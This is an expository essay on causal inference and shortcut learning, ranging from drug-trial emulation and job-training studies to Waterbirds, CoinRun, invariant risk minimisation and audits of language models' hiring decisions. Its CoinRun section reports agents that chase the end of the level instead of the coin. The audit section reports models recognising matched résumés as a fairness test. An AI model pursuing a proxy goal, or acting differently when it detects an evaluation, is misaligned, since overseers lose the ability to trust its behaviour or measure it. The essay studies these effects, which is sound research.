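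Agreement depended heavily on how closely the team could imitate the trial using the records. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials they could imitate closely and 0.53 for the other 16. The team made this division after seeing the results, which weakens it as evidence. In a 2024 analysis, Heyard and colleagues traced much of the variation to three differences in design: treatment that began in hospital, where claims don't record it well; trials that made patients stop an existing medicine on entry; and drugs that take a long time to work, which patients outside trials often stop taking too soon. If they are right, many of the disagreements arose because the imitation measured a different effect from the trial, and hidden confounding isn't needed to explain them. The team also chose trials that seemed possible to imitate, so their success rate may not apply to drug studies in general.

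### Job training

Economists had made this kind of comparison much earlier. In the 1970s the National Supported Work programme gave temporary jobs to people who had trouble finding work, choosing them at random from the applicants. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, compared the 297 men who got places with the 425 who did not. The programme raised participants' 1978 earnings by $886 on average.

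LaLonde then set aside the randomised control group and compared the trained men with men from two national surveys, as an economist without an experiment would have had to do. In the raw comparison with one survey, training appeared to reduce earnings by more than $15,000, because most men in the survey had steady jobs. Standard regression adjustments brought the estimate much closer to zero, but many of the adjusted estimates still had the wrong sign. Different methods gave very different answers, and the usual statistical checks did not reliably identify the accurate ones.

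Dehejia and Wahba (1999) argued that better methods would have succeeded. They matched trained men with survey members who had a similar estimated probability of entering the programme, and their estimates came close to the experimental result. But they needed two years of earlier earnings, so they used only 185 of the trained men and 260 of the controls, for whom the experimental effect was $1,794. Smith and Todd (2005) found that the success depended on this sample and on the variables used for matching. They attributed much of the bias to the data, because the surveys measured earnings differently from the experiment and covered different local labour markets.

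Imbens and Xu revisited the dispute in *LaLonde (1986) after Nearly Four Decades* (2024). They found that modern methods give similar estimates as long as the two groups overlap enough in their measured characteristics. These estimates may still not be causal, because the same hidden confounder could bias all of them. Imbens and Xu recommend placebo tests, such as estimating the "effect" of training on earnings from before it began. Training can't affect earlier earnings, so an estimated effect there means that the method has not removed all the confounding.

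### Advertising

Advertising platforms hold far more data on each person than the surveys LaLonde used. Gordon and colleagues (2019) studied 15 advertising experiments at Facebook, with 500 million observations of users. Each experiment randomly assigned users to a test group, which could see the advertisement, or a control group, which could not. Only some people in the test group saw it, so the researchers could also estimate its effect without the control group, by comparing people who saw it with people who didn't and adjusting for measured differences between them. These estimates were often very different from the experimental results.

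In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) repeated the exercise with 663 experiments and more than 5,000 recorded features of each user. They tried matching users on their probability of seeing the advertisement, and a machine-learning method that models this probability and the outcome. The table shows the median percentage by which advertising appeared to raise each kind of outcome.

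| Outcome | Experiment | Machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The better method still overstated the median effect on final steps almost fivefold. A platform chooses who sees an advertisement partly by predicting who will respond, and people have to be online to see it. For both reasons, the people who see it are more likely than others to buy even without it. The platform's selection process is complicated and keeps changing, and even 5,000 features did not capture enough of it to correct for the selection.

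The drug studies compared more similar groups, an advantage that has little to do with the amount of data. They mostly compared people starting one treatment with people starting an alternative for the same condition, so both groups had seen a doctor and received a prescription at about the same time. In the advertising data, the people who did not see an advertisement included many whom the platform had rated as unlikely to respond.

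## Changing the environment of a learned system

Drug trials and advertising experiments test whether one thing affects another in the world. Researchers run similar experiments on machine-learning systems, where calling a feature causal can mean either that it causes the right answer or that it causes the system's output.

Suppose a neural network forecasts storms from photographs of a weather station, and its forecasts depend on the barometer needle in the picture. The needle affects the forecasts but doesn't cause storms. If somebody moves the needle, the resulting change in the forecast is evidence about how the network works, and they would have to watch the sky to learn about storms.

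*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) studied classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the classifiers' training data, the word "never" is correlated with contradiction (an odds ratio of 2.86), but that alone doesn't show that a classifier uses the word. Ravuru and Srivastava removed 10 patterns that correlated with a label from sentences while preserving the right answer. The predictions of BERT, a language model from 2018, depended on nine of the patterns. Those of RoBERTa, a later model trained on the same sentences, depended on six.

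Another test is to change the whole environment so that the feature no longer predicts the right answer, and see which of the two the system follows.

### Why training favours shortcuts

Let X cause Y and Y cause S. Each variable is 0 or 1, and both values of Y are equally common. X agrees with Y 80% of the time and S agrees with Y 95% of the time. A system sees X and S and has to predict Y. In 1,000 training examples it would typically find:

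| | S agrees with Y | S disagrees with Y |
|---|---|---|
| X agrees with Y | 760 | 40 |
| X disagrees with Y | 190 | 10 |

X and S disagree in 230 examples. S is right in 190 of these and X in 40, so the best predictor follows S whenever they disagree. When they agree, following either gives the same prediction, so the best predictor always matches S and scores 95%.

If somebody then sets S at random, the same predictor scores 50%, while a rule that follows X still scores 80%. When X and S disagree, a predictor that reports probabilities gives S an 83% chance of being right, but S is now right only 20% of the time.

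Researchers call S a shortcut feature, meaning one that predicts the right answer in training but may not after the environment changes. Although S is an effect of Y, it predicts Y well and fails only when something changes S without changing Y.

More data from the same environment would make the system more confident in S, and the shortcut would score higher on held-out examples, 95% to 80%. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues trained image networks on 60,000 pictures of three-digit numbers in which the colour of the ink tracked the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on held-out pictures. When the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers conflicted with the digits' shapes 26% of the time, as often as answers based on colour would have. They also prove that no learner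 can guarantee the right answer on the decisive combinations if those combinations never occur in the data, however many examples it is trained on.

Randomising S in part of the training data would help only if that part were large enough. If S were random in a share r of the examples, it would agree with Y in 95% − 45% × r of all examples. X would predict Y better than S once r exceeded one third.

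The system in this example relies on the shortcut because it is more accurate, but a system can also rely on a shortcut because it is easier to learn. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) gives the example of a robot that always sees an object against the same background texture. The robot may learn to respond to the texture even if the object's shape and position are better guides to the right movement.

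### Causal confusion in imitation learning

Imitation learning trains a system to copy an expert's recorded actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking, so the light predicts braking well in the recordings, and a system that sees the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the system itself has braked, so the system doesn't start braking when a pedestrian steps out. A system that can't see the dashboard has to learn to respond to the pedestrian, so it drives better despite having less information.

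De Haan and colleagues reproduced this in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. Some systems received the expert's previous action as an extra input. In the games, this input was a small number drawn on the screen. Other systems had the same architecture and demonstrations but not the extra input. Both kinds predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. When they acted for themselves, the systems with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to match the others, or never matched them. In Pong, the systems with the extra input predicted the expert's moves better than the others but scored worse.

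*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that the researchers had added the cue themselves. But similar cues also occur naturally, because a system that sees several past frames can often infer the expert's last action and repeat it. De Haan and colleagues found signs of this in an earlier driving experiment by Wang and others, set in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Systems that saw the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than systems that didn't (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But when they drove, they covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions, although collisions varied a lot between runs. Ordinary overfitting would have shown up in the held-out predictions, so a misleading cue is a plausible explanation, but the experiment wasn't designed to test for one.

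As a remedy, De Haan and colleagues proposed using interventions to find the expert's real reasons. They trained one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden, ran it with different subsets, and kept the inputs that led to high rewards. In the two control tasks, this identified the true causes within tens of episodes. Asking the expert what to do in selected situations also worked there, but not in the Atari games. The method needs inputs already separated into meaningful variables. When the researchers mixed together the inputs of one control task, performance fell.

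Another option is to intervene on the starting conditions, which an experimenter can usually set. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) use such interventions to decide which inputs to hide, without needing rewards or an expert to question. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influenced the expert, and they test it on two simple simulated systems.

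Some robots trained by imitation to follow written instructions respond to the camera angle instead. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a robot model called π0 on one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave it the second instruction from viewpoint A, it carried out the first. In training, the viewpoint had predicted the task as well as the words did.

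They trace the problem to how laboratories collect data. Open X-Embodiment, a standard collection of more than a million robot recordings, combines many smaller sets, each with its own rooms, cameras and tasks. Xing and colleagues consider two sets of equal size that have nothing in common, and measure how strongly a relevant factor (such as the task) depends on an irrelevant one (such as the viewpoint). On a scale from 0 to 1, the dependence is

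4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the variety of both factors within each set, measured in bits. If each set has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the dependence is 1. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, C is 8 and the dependence falls to one third. The viewpoint still reveals which set a recording came from, but no longer which task to do. Sharing viewpoints between the sets weakens the dependence further.

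The choice of model matters as well as the data. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several robot models on the same two simulated tasks, each with its own viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. They recorded how often each robot did the task it was told to do and how often it followed the viewpoint and did the other task instead. SmolVLA, the smallest model family in the comparison, never followed the viewpoint. When the researchers replaced the part of SmolVLA that processes images and language with the one π0 uses, it followed the viewpoint more than any of their other variants did. With a replacement that scored better on general benchmarks, the robot also often followed the viewpoint.

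A version of SmolVLA without earlier training on robot actions also avoided the shortcut by ignoring the viewpoint, but it succeeded less often than the full model on the swapped tasks. Gerigk and colleagues then changed the training so that the visual part of the model made the task harder to identify from the image. They report that this often eliminated the shortcut, both in simulation and on real robots.

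### Birds and backgrounds

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, called Waterbirds, 95% of waterbirds appeared over water and 95% of landbirds in front of a forest. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds, so the background carried no information about the kind of bird.

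A standard image network got 97.3% of the test pictures right on average, with the four combinations of bird and background weighted by their share of the training data. That weighting almost hid the network's failure on its worst combination, where it got only 60.0% right. The gap doesn't measure reliance on the background alone, because one kind of bird may be harder to recognise against any background, and the network had seen few examples of the rare combinations.

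The same pattern appeared in two existing datasets. In one, which had few blond men, a network that classified celebrities' hair as blond or dark scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% on its worst group. In the other, a language model that judged pairs of sentences scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% on its worst group.

Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to minimise the error in whichever group was doing worst, a method called group distributionally robust optimisation. In the example with X, Y and S, this method favours X, because a rule that follows X is right 80% of the time in every group, while a rule that follows S is always wrong in the groups where S disagrees with Y.

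On its own the method helped with the birds, raising worst-group accuracy to 76.9%, but not with the faces. The networks were large enough to fit every training picture, so no group had any training error left to reduce. It worked much better with a strong penalty on large weights, which stopped the networks from memorising the rare pictures:

| Worst-group test accuracy | Birds | Faces |
|---|---|---|
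| Ordinary training | 60.0% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary training, strong penalty | 21.3% | 37.8% |
| Worst-group training, strong penalty | 84.6% | 86.7% |

With the penalty alone, networks traded accuracy on the rare groups for accuracy on the common ones. The method also requires someone to suspect the shortcut in advance and label every training example with it. Its success may not carry over to other changes. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) altered the mix of species within the rare group of Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell notably for most existing methods.

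Newer models learn from so much data that nobody can list their shortcuts beforehand. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) started from questions about real images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, and kept those where people and models judged that a spurious correlation had caused the error, which gave 124 kinds of shortcut. The best of 15 models that process images and text answered 37.1% of the questions correctly. Because the questions came from one model's mistakes, low scores were likely, and the figure doesn't show how often such models fail in ordinary use. Training on artificial examples of some shortcuts raised accuracy on other, unseen ones to 78.4%, which suggests that a model can learn a general tendency to use the whole image.

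*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models also rely on correlations between sentence structure and topic, and do worse when a familiar structure appears in an unfamiliar topic. The paper calls its explanation speculative for GPT-4o and Llama 4, because outsiders don't know whether their training data contained the correlation. It did not test models trained to reason in writing before they answer.

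### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to collect a coin while avoiding monsters and other obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play it by trial and error, rewarding them for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward.

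The researchers then placed the coin at random. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from cases where an agent fails to do anything sensible in a new environment. The coin may still have had some influence, because the trained agent hit it more often than an agent that couldn't see it would by accident.

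With the coin moved elsewhere, the end of the level still coincided with a wall, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 trials where it got that far. The critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, and its estimates did not discernibly change when a coin was present. The agent had been trained using the critic's estimates, yet it ended up pursuing something different from what the critic valued.

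In another test, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. It is hard to call this a mistake, because nothing in training showed whether colour or shape mattered.

A real cause of reward can mislead an agent too. In a third game, an agent collected keys to open chests and earned a reward for each chest it opened. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

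Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. The example with X, Y and S needed one third because X was often wrong there. The coin always brings the reward, so even a few levels with the coin away from the end favor "reach the coin" over "go to the end". *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find it anywhere, so the variation need not cover every position. In a maze, though, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the goal over quite a large area before agents stopped relying on its usual location.

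*CoinRun* (2023) tried a different remedy, letting an agent keep learning in the changed levels without any information about rewards there. It reports that this agent generalised correctly. This test is easier than the one the original agents faced, because the agent has seen levels where the coin is not at the end.

Similar behaviour has appeared in robots trained by imitation. When Xing and colleagues told three general-purpose robot models to put a spoon on a towel in simulation, all three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different part of their training data. As in CoinRun, the models kept their skill in the changed environment but no longer pursued the intended goal.

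### Training on varied environments

A learner can tell a shortcut from a cause if the shortcut's reliability varies between environments and the cause's doesn't. In 2016, Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen turned this idea into a statistical procedure called invariant causal prediction.

Suppose we have data on X, Y and S from two environments. X is 1 in half of all cases in environment A and in 90% of cases in environment B. S agrees with Y 95% of the time in A and 85% in B. X agrees with Y 80% of the time in both. The procedure takes each set of features and tests whether Y depends on it in the same way everywhere:

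| Cases considered | Y = 1 in A | Y = 1 in B |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 50% | 74% |
| X = 1 | 80% | 80% |
| S = 0 | 5% | 33% |
| X = 1 and S = 0 | 17% | 41% |

Only X on its own passes, so the procedure reports X as a cause of Y. If several sets pass, it reports only the features they all share. For example, if X had the same distribution in both environments, the empty set would pass too, and the procedure would report nothing. Reporting only shared features guarantees, with a probability the researcher chooses, that everything reported is a direct cause. The guarantee depends on several assumptions, most importantly that no environment changes how Y responds to its causes.

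Because an image doesn't come with a list of features such as X and S, Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation in 2019, in which a network learns its own features. It also learns a final classifier, which has to be the best possible one for those features in every training environment. A classifier that relied on S should be more confident in environment A than in B, so no single classifier would be best in both. In practice, the method adds a penalty whenever scaling the network's outputs up or down would reduce its error in some environment.

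Their demonstration used coloured digits. A digit's shape predicted its label 75% of the time, while its colour predicted the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. In the test environment, colour predicted the label only 10% of the time. Ordinary training reached about 17% accuracy there, and the new method about 67%.

Two of the method's inventors, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, soon published a sceptical comparison, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They ran ordinary training and a range of specialised methods on seven datasets, tuning each with the same effort. Ordinary training on the pooled data did about as well as any of the specialised methods. They also stressed that somebody must choose the settings of such methods, and that choosing them by performance in the test environment uses information a learner wouldn't have.

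Other critics found problems in the theory. Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues showed in 2020 that, even in a simple linear model, the method can fail unless there are more training environments than spurious features. With more complicated models, it can fail badly on test data that differ enough from the training data. Pritish Kamath and colleagues showed in 2021 that the penalty used in practice can accept predictors that aren't invariant, even in problems with only two binary features.

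Defenders of invariance replied that how it compares with ordinary training depends on what changes between environments. Kartik Ahuja and colleagues argued in 2020 that if only the mix of inputs changes, ordinary training should do about as well. They expected invariance to do better when the inputs include effects of the label or share a hidden cause with it. In 2022, Nanyang Ye and colleagues separated benchmarks where images take on a new style, such as sketches instead of photographs, from benchmarks where a correlation changes. Methods that beat ordinary training on one kind often failed to beat it on the other.

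These replies weaken the benchmark comparison as evidence about shortcuts, since a sketch of a dog is hard to recognise for reasons that have little to do with a misleading background. They don't answer the theoretical objections. All of these methods also need the relevant features to vary separately in training. If every training level has the coin at the end, "reach the coin" and "go to the end" are both invariant, and the methods can't distinguish them.

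### What an adaptable agent must have learned

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that adapts well enough to enough changes in its environment must know what causes what, and cannot rely on rules of thumb alone.

In their setting, an agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a payoff. Before the agent observes anything, somebody may intervene on any variable in the environment by setting it, shifting it or changing it by some other fixed rule, or may choose at random between several such interventions. The agent knows which intervention or mixture it faces but can't practise under it. If it makes the best decision in every case, its decisions alone are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables that influence the payoff.

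The proof uses the points at which the agent's guess changes. Suppose an agent earns 1 for guessing Y correctly and can't see X or S. With probability q somebody sets Y to 0, and otherwise they set X to 1. If Y is 1 with probability p when X is set to 1, then Y is 1 overall with probability (1 − q)p. The best guess switches from 1 to 0 when this falls to one half. If the agent switches at q = 0.375, then p is 0.5/0.625 = 0.8, so its guesses show the effect of setting X. If S were set instead of X, the switching point would be the same for both values of S, because S doesn't affect Y.

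An imperfect agent's choices reveal its model less precisely. If its expected payoff may fall short of the best by up to 0.05, it could switch anywhere between q = 0.34 and q = 0.41, which would put p between 0.76 and 0.84. Richens and Everitt show that the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to this shortfall when the shortfall is small, and that the reconstruction may miss weak causal links. They also prove a converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough for approximately optimal decisions under these interventions.

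The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its payoff. This fits forecasting the weather, but not driving a car.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves. An agent that should always do the same thing needs no model.
- The interventions cover every relevant variable, including all common causes, whether or not the agent can observe them.
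- The environment isn't one of a negligible set of finely balanced exceptions, for example where a variable changes how widely outcomes vary but not their average.

Here, "learned a causal model" means only that somebody could work out the model from the agent's decisions. The agent need not store a graph. Finding out how a network represents such information takes experiments on its internal states.

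The bird classifiers and CoinRun agents each failed under a single kind of change, so they are far from meeting the theorem's conditions. Nobody could test a real system under every mixture of interventions. The theorem is more useful as a limit on training. A model in which labels cause features and a model in which features cause labels can produce exactly the same data. An agent that adapts well to interventions on both labels and features must have learned which model is true, so no training method can produce such an agent from those data without further assumptions. Data from several environments, or assumptions about the form of the equations, can supply the missing information.

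Richens and Everitt expected the theorem to extend to agents whose decisions affect their environment. A later paper states this extension in its title, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*. Richens and Everitt also proved a related result with David Abel and Alexis Bellot in *General agents contain world models* (2025), using varied goals instead of varied environments. An agent that can reliably achieve many different multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of how its environment responds to its actions. The longer the sequences of steps it can manage, the more accurate the model must be.

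## Editing one feature of the input

To find out whether the storm-forecasting network uses the barometer needle, a researcher can take a photograph of the weather station, move the needle in it, leave everything else alone and run both versions through the network. The needle is the only difference between the two pictures, so it accounts for any difference between the two forecasts. Repeating this with many photographs gives the needle's average effect:

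average effect = average of [f(low needle, rest of picture) − f(high needle, rest of picture)],

where f is the network's forecast. The same design works for a word in a text, the name on a job application or a hint planted in a question.

In the training photographs, a low needle might usually appear under a dark sky. The two pictures in an edited pair differ only in the needle, so its position no longer correlates with the sky or anything else in the picture. A drug trial breaks such correlations only approximately, and nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

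The predictor that always followed the shortcut S agrees with X 77% of the time, because X and S had the same value in 770 of its 1,000 training examples. Editing one feature at a time shows that its output depends on S and not on X, since flipping S always changes the output and flipping X while holding S fixed never does.

### Names on job applications

Economists used this design on employers before anyone used it on language models. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to job ads in Boston and Chicago newspapers and randomly gave each one a White-sounding or African-American-sounding name. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. According to NBER's *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, applicants with White names needed to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, while those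 with African-American names needed to send about 15.

The experiment sets only the name, so it avoids Holland and Rubin's objection to causal claims about race. It does not show what employers infer from the name, though Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers were inferring social class.

An employer who received the same résumé twice under different names would probably notice, which is a good reason to randomise names across résumés instead. A language model can judge each résumé in a separate request, so an auditor can submit the same résumé under both names.

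Gao, Jiang and Yan did this with 14 models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026). They asked each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to whether an applicant should get a phone interview. The two applications in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in whether the name was typically White or typically Black. The table shows two of the models. The split for Llama follows from its published gap and its total of 3,643 differing pairs.

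| | GPT-3.5-turbo | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes only with the White name | 953 | about 1,460 |
| Yes only with the Black name | 443 | about 2,180 |
| Same answer for both | 22,628 | 20,381 |
| **Gap in favour of White names** | **2.12 points** | **−3.01 points** |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, gave different answers in only 5.8% of pairs, but more than two thirds of those favoured the White name. Some pairs may differ because of one particular name, so the evidence about race is how much more often the differing pairs favour one group than the other. Llama answered yes only for the White name in more pairs than GPT-3.5-turbo did, even though its overall gap favours the other group. The average gap can be near zero even when many decisions depended on the name.

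None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured White names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, or seven after correcting for the number of models tested. Gao and colleagues think changes in later stages of training may have reversed the gap, but they didn't test this explanation and had only one earlier model to compare with.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The requests concerned jobs, loans and emergency care, and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between White names and other names was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Both audits included a version of Qwen3.5, which favoured Black names by 1.04 points in the earlier audit. A gap of that size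 in one of five models would move the pooled result by about 0.2 points, so the two audits don't necessarily conflict.

The ranking task exposed a weakness of perfectly matched pairs. When four candidates' applications were identical or differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, the models ranked them all equal. When asked an open question about the purpose of such a request, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also ranked applications of varying quality, rotating the names so that every group had equally good applications overall. The models then volunteered that it was a fairness test only 2% of the time. In these rankings, being listed first helped a candidate by 0.11 places. This was about twice the largest effect of a name, though the difference could be due to chance.

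Vohra and Ravikiran also caught a mistake in one of their own checks. Rewording the instructions seemed to lower ratings for Black names by 0.32 points relative to White names. But in the subset of results they compared, the Black names were attached to weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 out of 5 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the White names. The researchers had controlled every input, but their choice of which results to compare reintroduced a confounder. Comparing names on the same applications reduced the effect to 0.01 points.

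### Finding shortcuts in text and removing them

Someone who audits how a model treats names already knows which feature to edit. UNMASK, the method that Ravuru and Srivastava applied to BERT and RoBERTa, also searches for the features to edit.

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any example, such as whether the second sentence contains a word from a list of negations. This produced 625 candidates.
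2. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches the description, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty lines. Removing duplicates and code that still failed left 172 patterns.
3. UNMASK tests which patterns correlate with a label in 70% of the examples and again in the other 30%. The odds of the label must be at least 1.5 times as high when the pattern is present. It then ranks the survivors and keeps ten that don't overlap too much.
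4. For each classifier, it looks at examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. A pattern goes forward if the classifier wrongly chooses the associated label more often there than in examples without the pattern. All ten went forward for both classifiers.
5. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the right answer the same. The code from the first step checks that the pattern has gone. Qwen3-32B then works out the right answer without seeing the original label, and a rewrite that fails either check goes back to GPT-4o with feedback.
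6. The classifier reads both versions, and UNMASK subtracts the original probability of the associated label from the edited one.

UNMASK calls a pattern causally exploited if removing it lowers that probability by more than 3 percentage points on average, with p < 0.01 in a paired t-test.

Editing shared words had the largest effect. When GPT-4o rewrote examples whose two sentences had more than two words in common, the probability that BERT assigned to "the second follows from the first" fell by 15 points. Removing negation words lowered the probability of contradiction by about 8 points. Both classifiers received the same edited texts, but three patterns affected BERT and not RoBERTa, all of them linked to contradiction.

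The pattern with the strongest correlation failed the test for both classifiers. Contradiction was far more likely when the first sentence contained a word like "always" and the second a word like "never" (an odds ratio of 10). Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that neither classifier exploits the pattern. But removing it lowered the probability of contradiction by an average of 7.4 points, more than for two patterns that passed. The test used only 27 edited examples, so the pattern may have failed for lack of data.

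A reviewer checked 100 of the accepted edits. The pattern was gone in 98, and the right answer was unchanged in 94. Among the 50 edits to sentence pairs, the right answer was unchanged in 45. Even a small error rate matters, because if one edit in ten turned a contradiction into a pair with no clear relation, a perfect reader would lower its probability of contradiction by up to 10 points on average, which is as large as several of the measured effects. However, the reviewer was strict and counted softening "never" to "rarely" as changing the right answer. On a lenient reading, the right answer was unchanged in all 50 sentence pairs.

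Three of the patterns did not affect RoBERTa, so this explanation is unlikely to account for their effect on BERT. For shared words, separate evidence comes from HANS, a test designed so that relying on them gives wrong answers. On the HANS examples where shared words wrongly suggested that the second sentence followed from the first, BERT was right 9.5% of the time, compared with 80.5% for RoBERTa. Retraining BERT to rely less on the verified patterns raised its overall HANS score from 52% to 65%.

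### Objects in unlikely company

Models that answer questions about pictures sometimes report objects that aren't there, or miss objects in unusual surroundings. *Causal-HalBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens because some objects usually appear together in training pictures. For instance, skis usually appear with people, so a model might overlook skis under a bear's paws.

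For each photograph, they picked an object to replace and a second object that often appears with it. Google's Gemini model chose a replacement that rarely appears with the second object, and an image generator painted it in. After discarding poor results by hand, the researchers had 1,387 altered versions of 757 photographs. They then asked about three kinds of object:

- the second object, which is in both pictures (the skis);
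- objects that often accompany the one they removed but are in neither picture;
- the replacement, which is only in the altered picture (the bear).

If a model relies on which objects usually appear together, replacing the person should make it less accurate about the skis. It should also become more accurate about absent objects, because the picture no longer contains a cue for them. The table gives results for four of the nine models.

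| Model | Fall in accuracy, object in both | Rise in accuracy, object in neither | Replacements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.6 points | 1.5 points | 12.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.1 points | 0.3 points | 21.4% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 5.4 points | 10.2 points | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.8 points | 0.5 points | 27.3% |

All nine models became less accurate about the object that was still there. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the painting may interfere, for example by damaging nearby objects. Models may also answer "no" more often when a picture looks odd, which would lower their accuracy on objects that are present and raise it on objects that are absent. Relying on accompanying objects would produce the same pattern. Repainting the original object in the same way would help separate the two explanations.

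The figures for missed replacements are harder to interpret because they have no paired comparison. A model may miss a bear painted near skis because the two rarely appear together, or because it often misses painted bears in any setting. The researchers did check the edits with software that scores how well a picture matches a phrase, and confirmed that the altered area resembled the new object more than the old one.

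### Dividing credit between correlated inputs

Shapley values, which come from game theory, are a common way to measure how much each input contributed to a single prediction. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the expected output when that input is revealed, taken over every order in which the inputs could be revealed one at a time. Calculating it requires an expected output for cases where only some inputs are known, and researchers disagree about how to fill in the others.

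The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ ignores x₂. Suppose that in the data x₂ always equals x₁, and both are 1 or −1 with equal probability. To explain the output of f when both inputs are 1, we can treat one input as known and fill in the other in two ways. Conditioning draws the unknown input from the values that occur with the known input in the data. Intervention sets the known input and draws the other from its usual distribution, regardless of the known input's value.

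| Inputs revealed | Expected output, conditioning | Expected output, intervention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under conditioning, whichever input is revealed first raises the expected output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets half the credit. Under intervention, revealing x₂ doesn't change the expected output in either order, so x₁ gets all the credit.

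Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for intervention. They distinguish a feature of an object in the world from the number somebody feeds into the program. Features in the world may cause one another or share a cause. Inside the program, however, the inputs cause the output, and one can change any input without changing the others. The effect of setting some inputs is therefore

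E[Y | do(x_T)] = E[f(x_T, the other inputs)],

where x_T stands for the inputs we set, and the others keep their usual joint distribution. This is the back-door formula again, with the other inputs as the adjustment set. Nobody needs to know how the features are related in the world to calculate it.

Janzing and colleagues criticize the theory behind SHAP, a widely used software package that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by conditioning, but used the unconditional average as an approximation because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the unconditional average was the right quantity, and that later attempts to improve the approximation by conditioning more accurately made it worse.

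They also compared the two methods on linear models, taking the correct credit for an input to be its coefficient times its distance from its mean. Intervention came closer to this than conditioning did. But intervention on a linear model gives exactly that formula, so the comparison is unlikely to persuade anyone who rejects intervention as the standard.

The argument for conditioning starts from the fact that many functions can agree on all the data. In the example, x₁, x₂ and 11x₁ − 10x₂ give the same output for every input that occurs. Conditioning only uses those inputs, so it gives x₁ and x₂ half the credit each for all three functions. Intervention gives different answers for each function, and for the third it assigns a credit of 11 to x₁ and −10 to x₂ to explain an output of 1.

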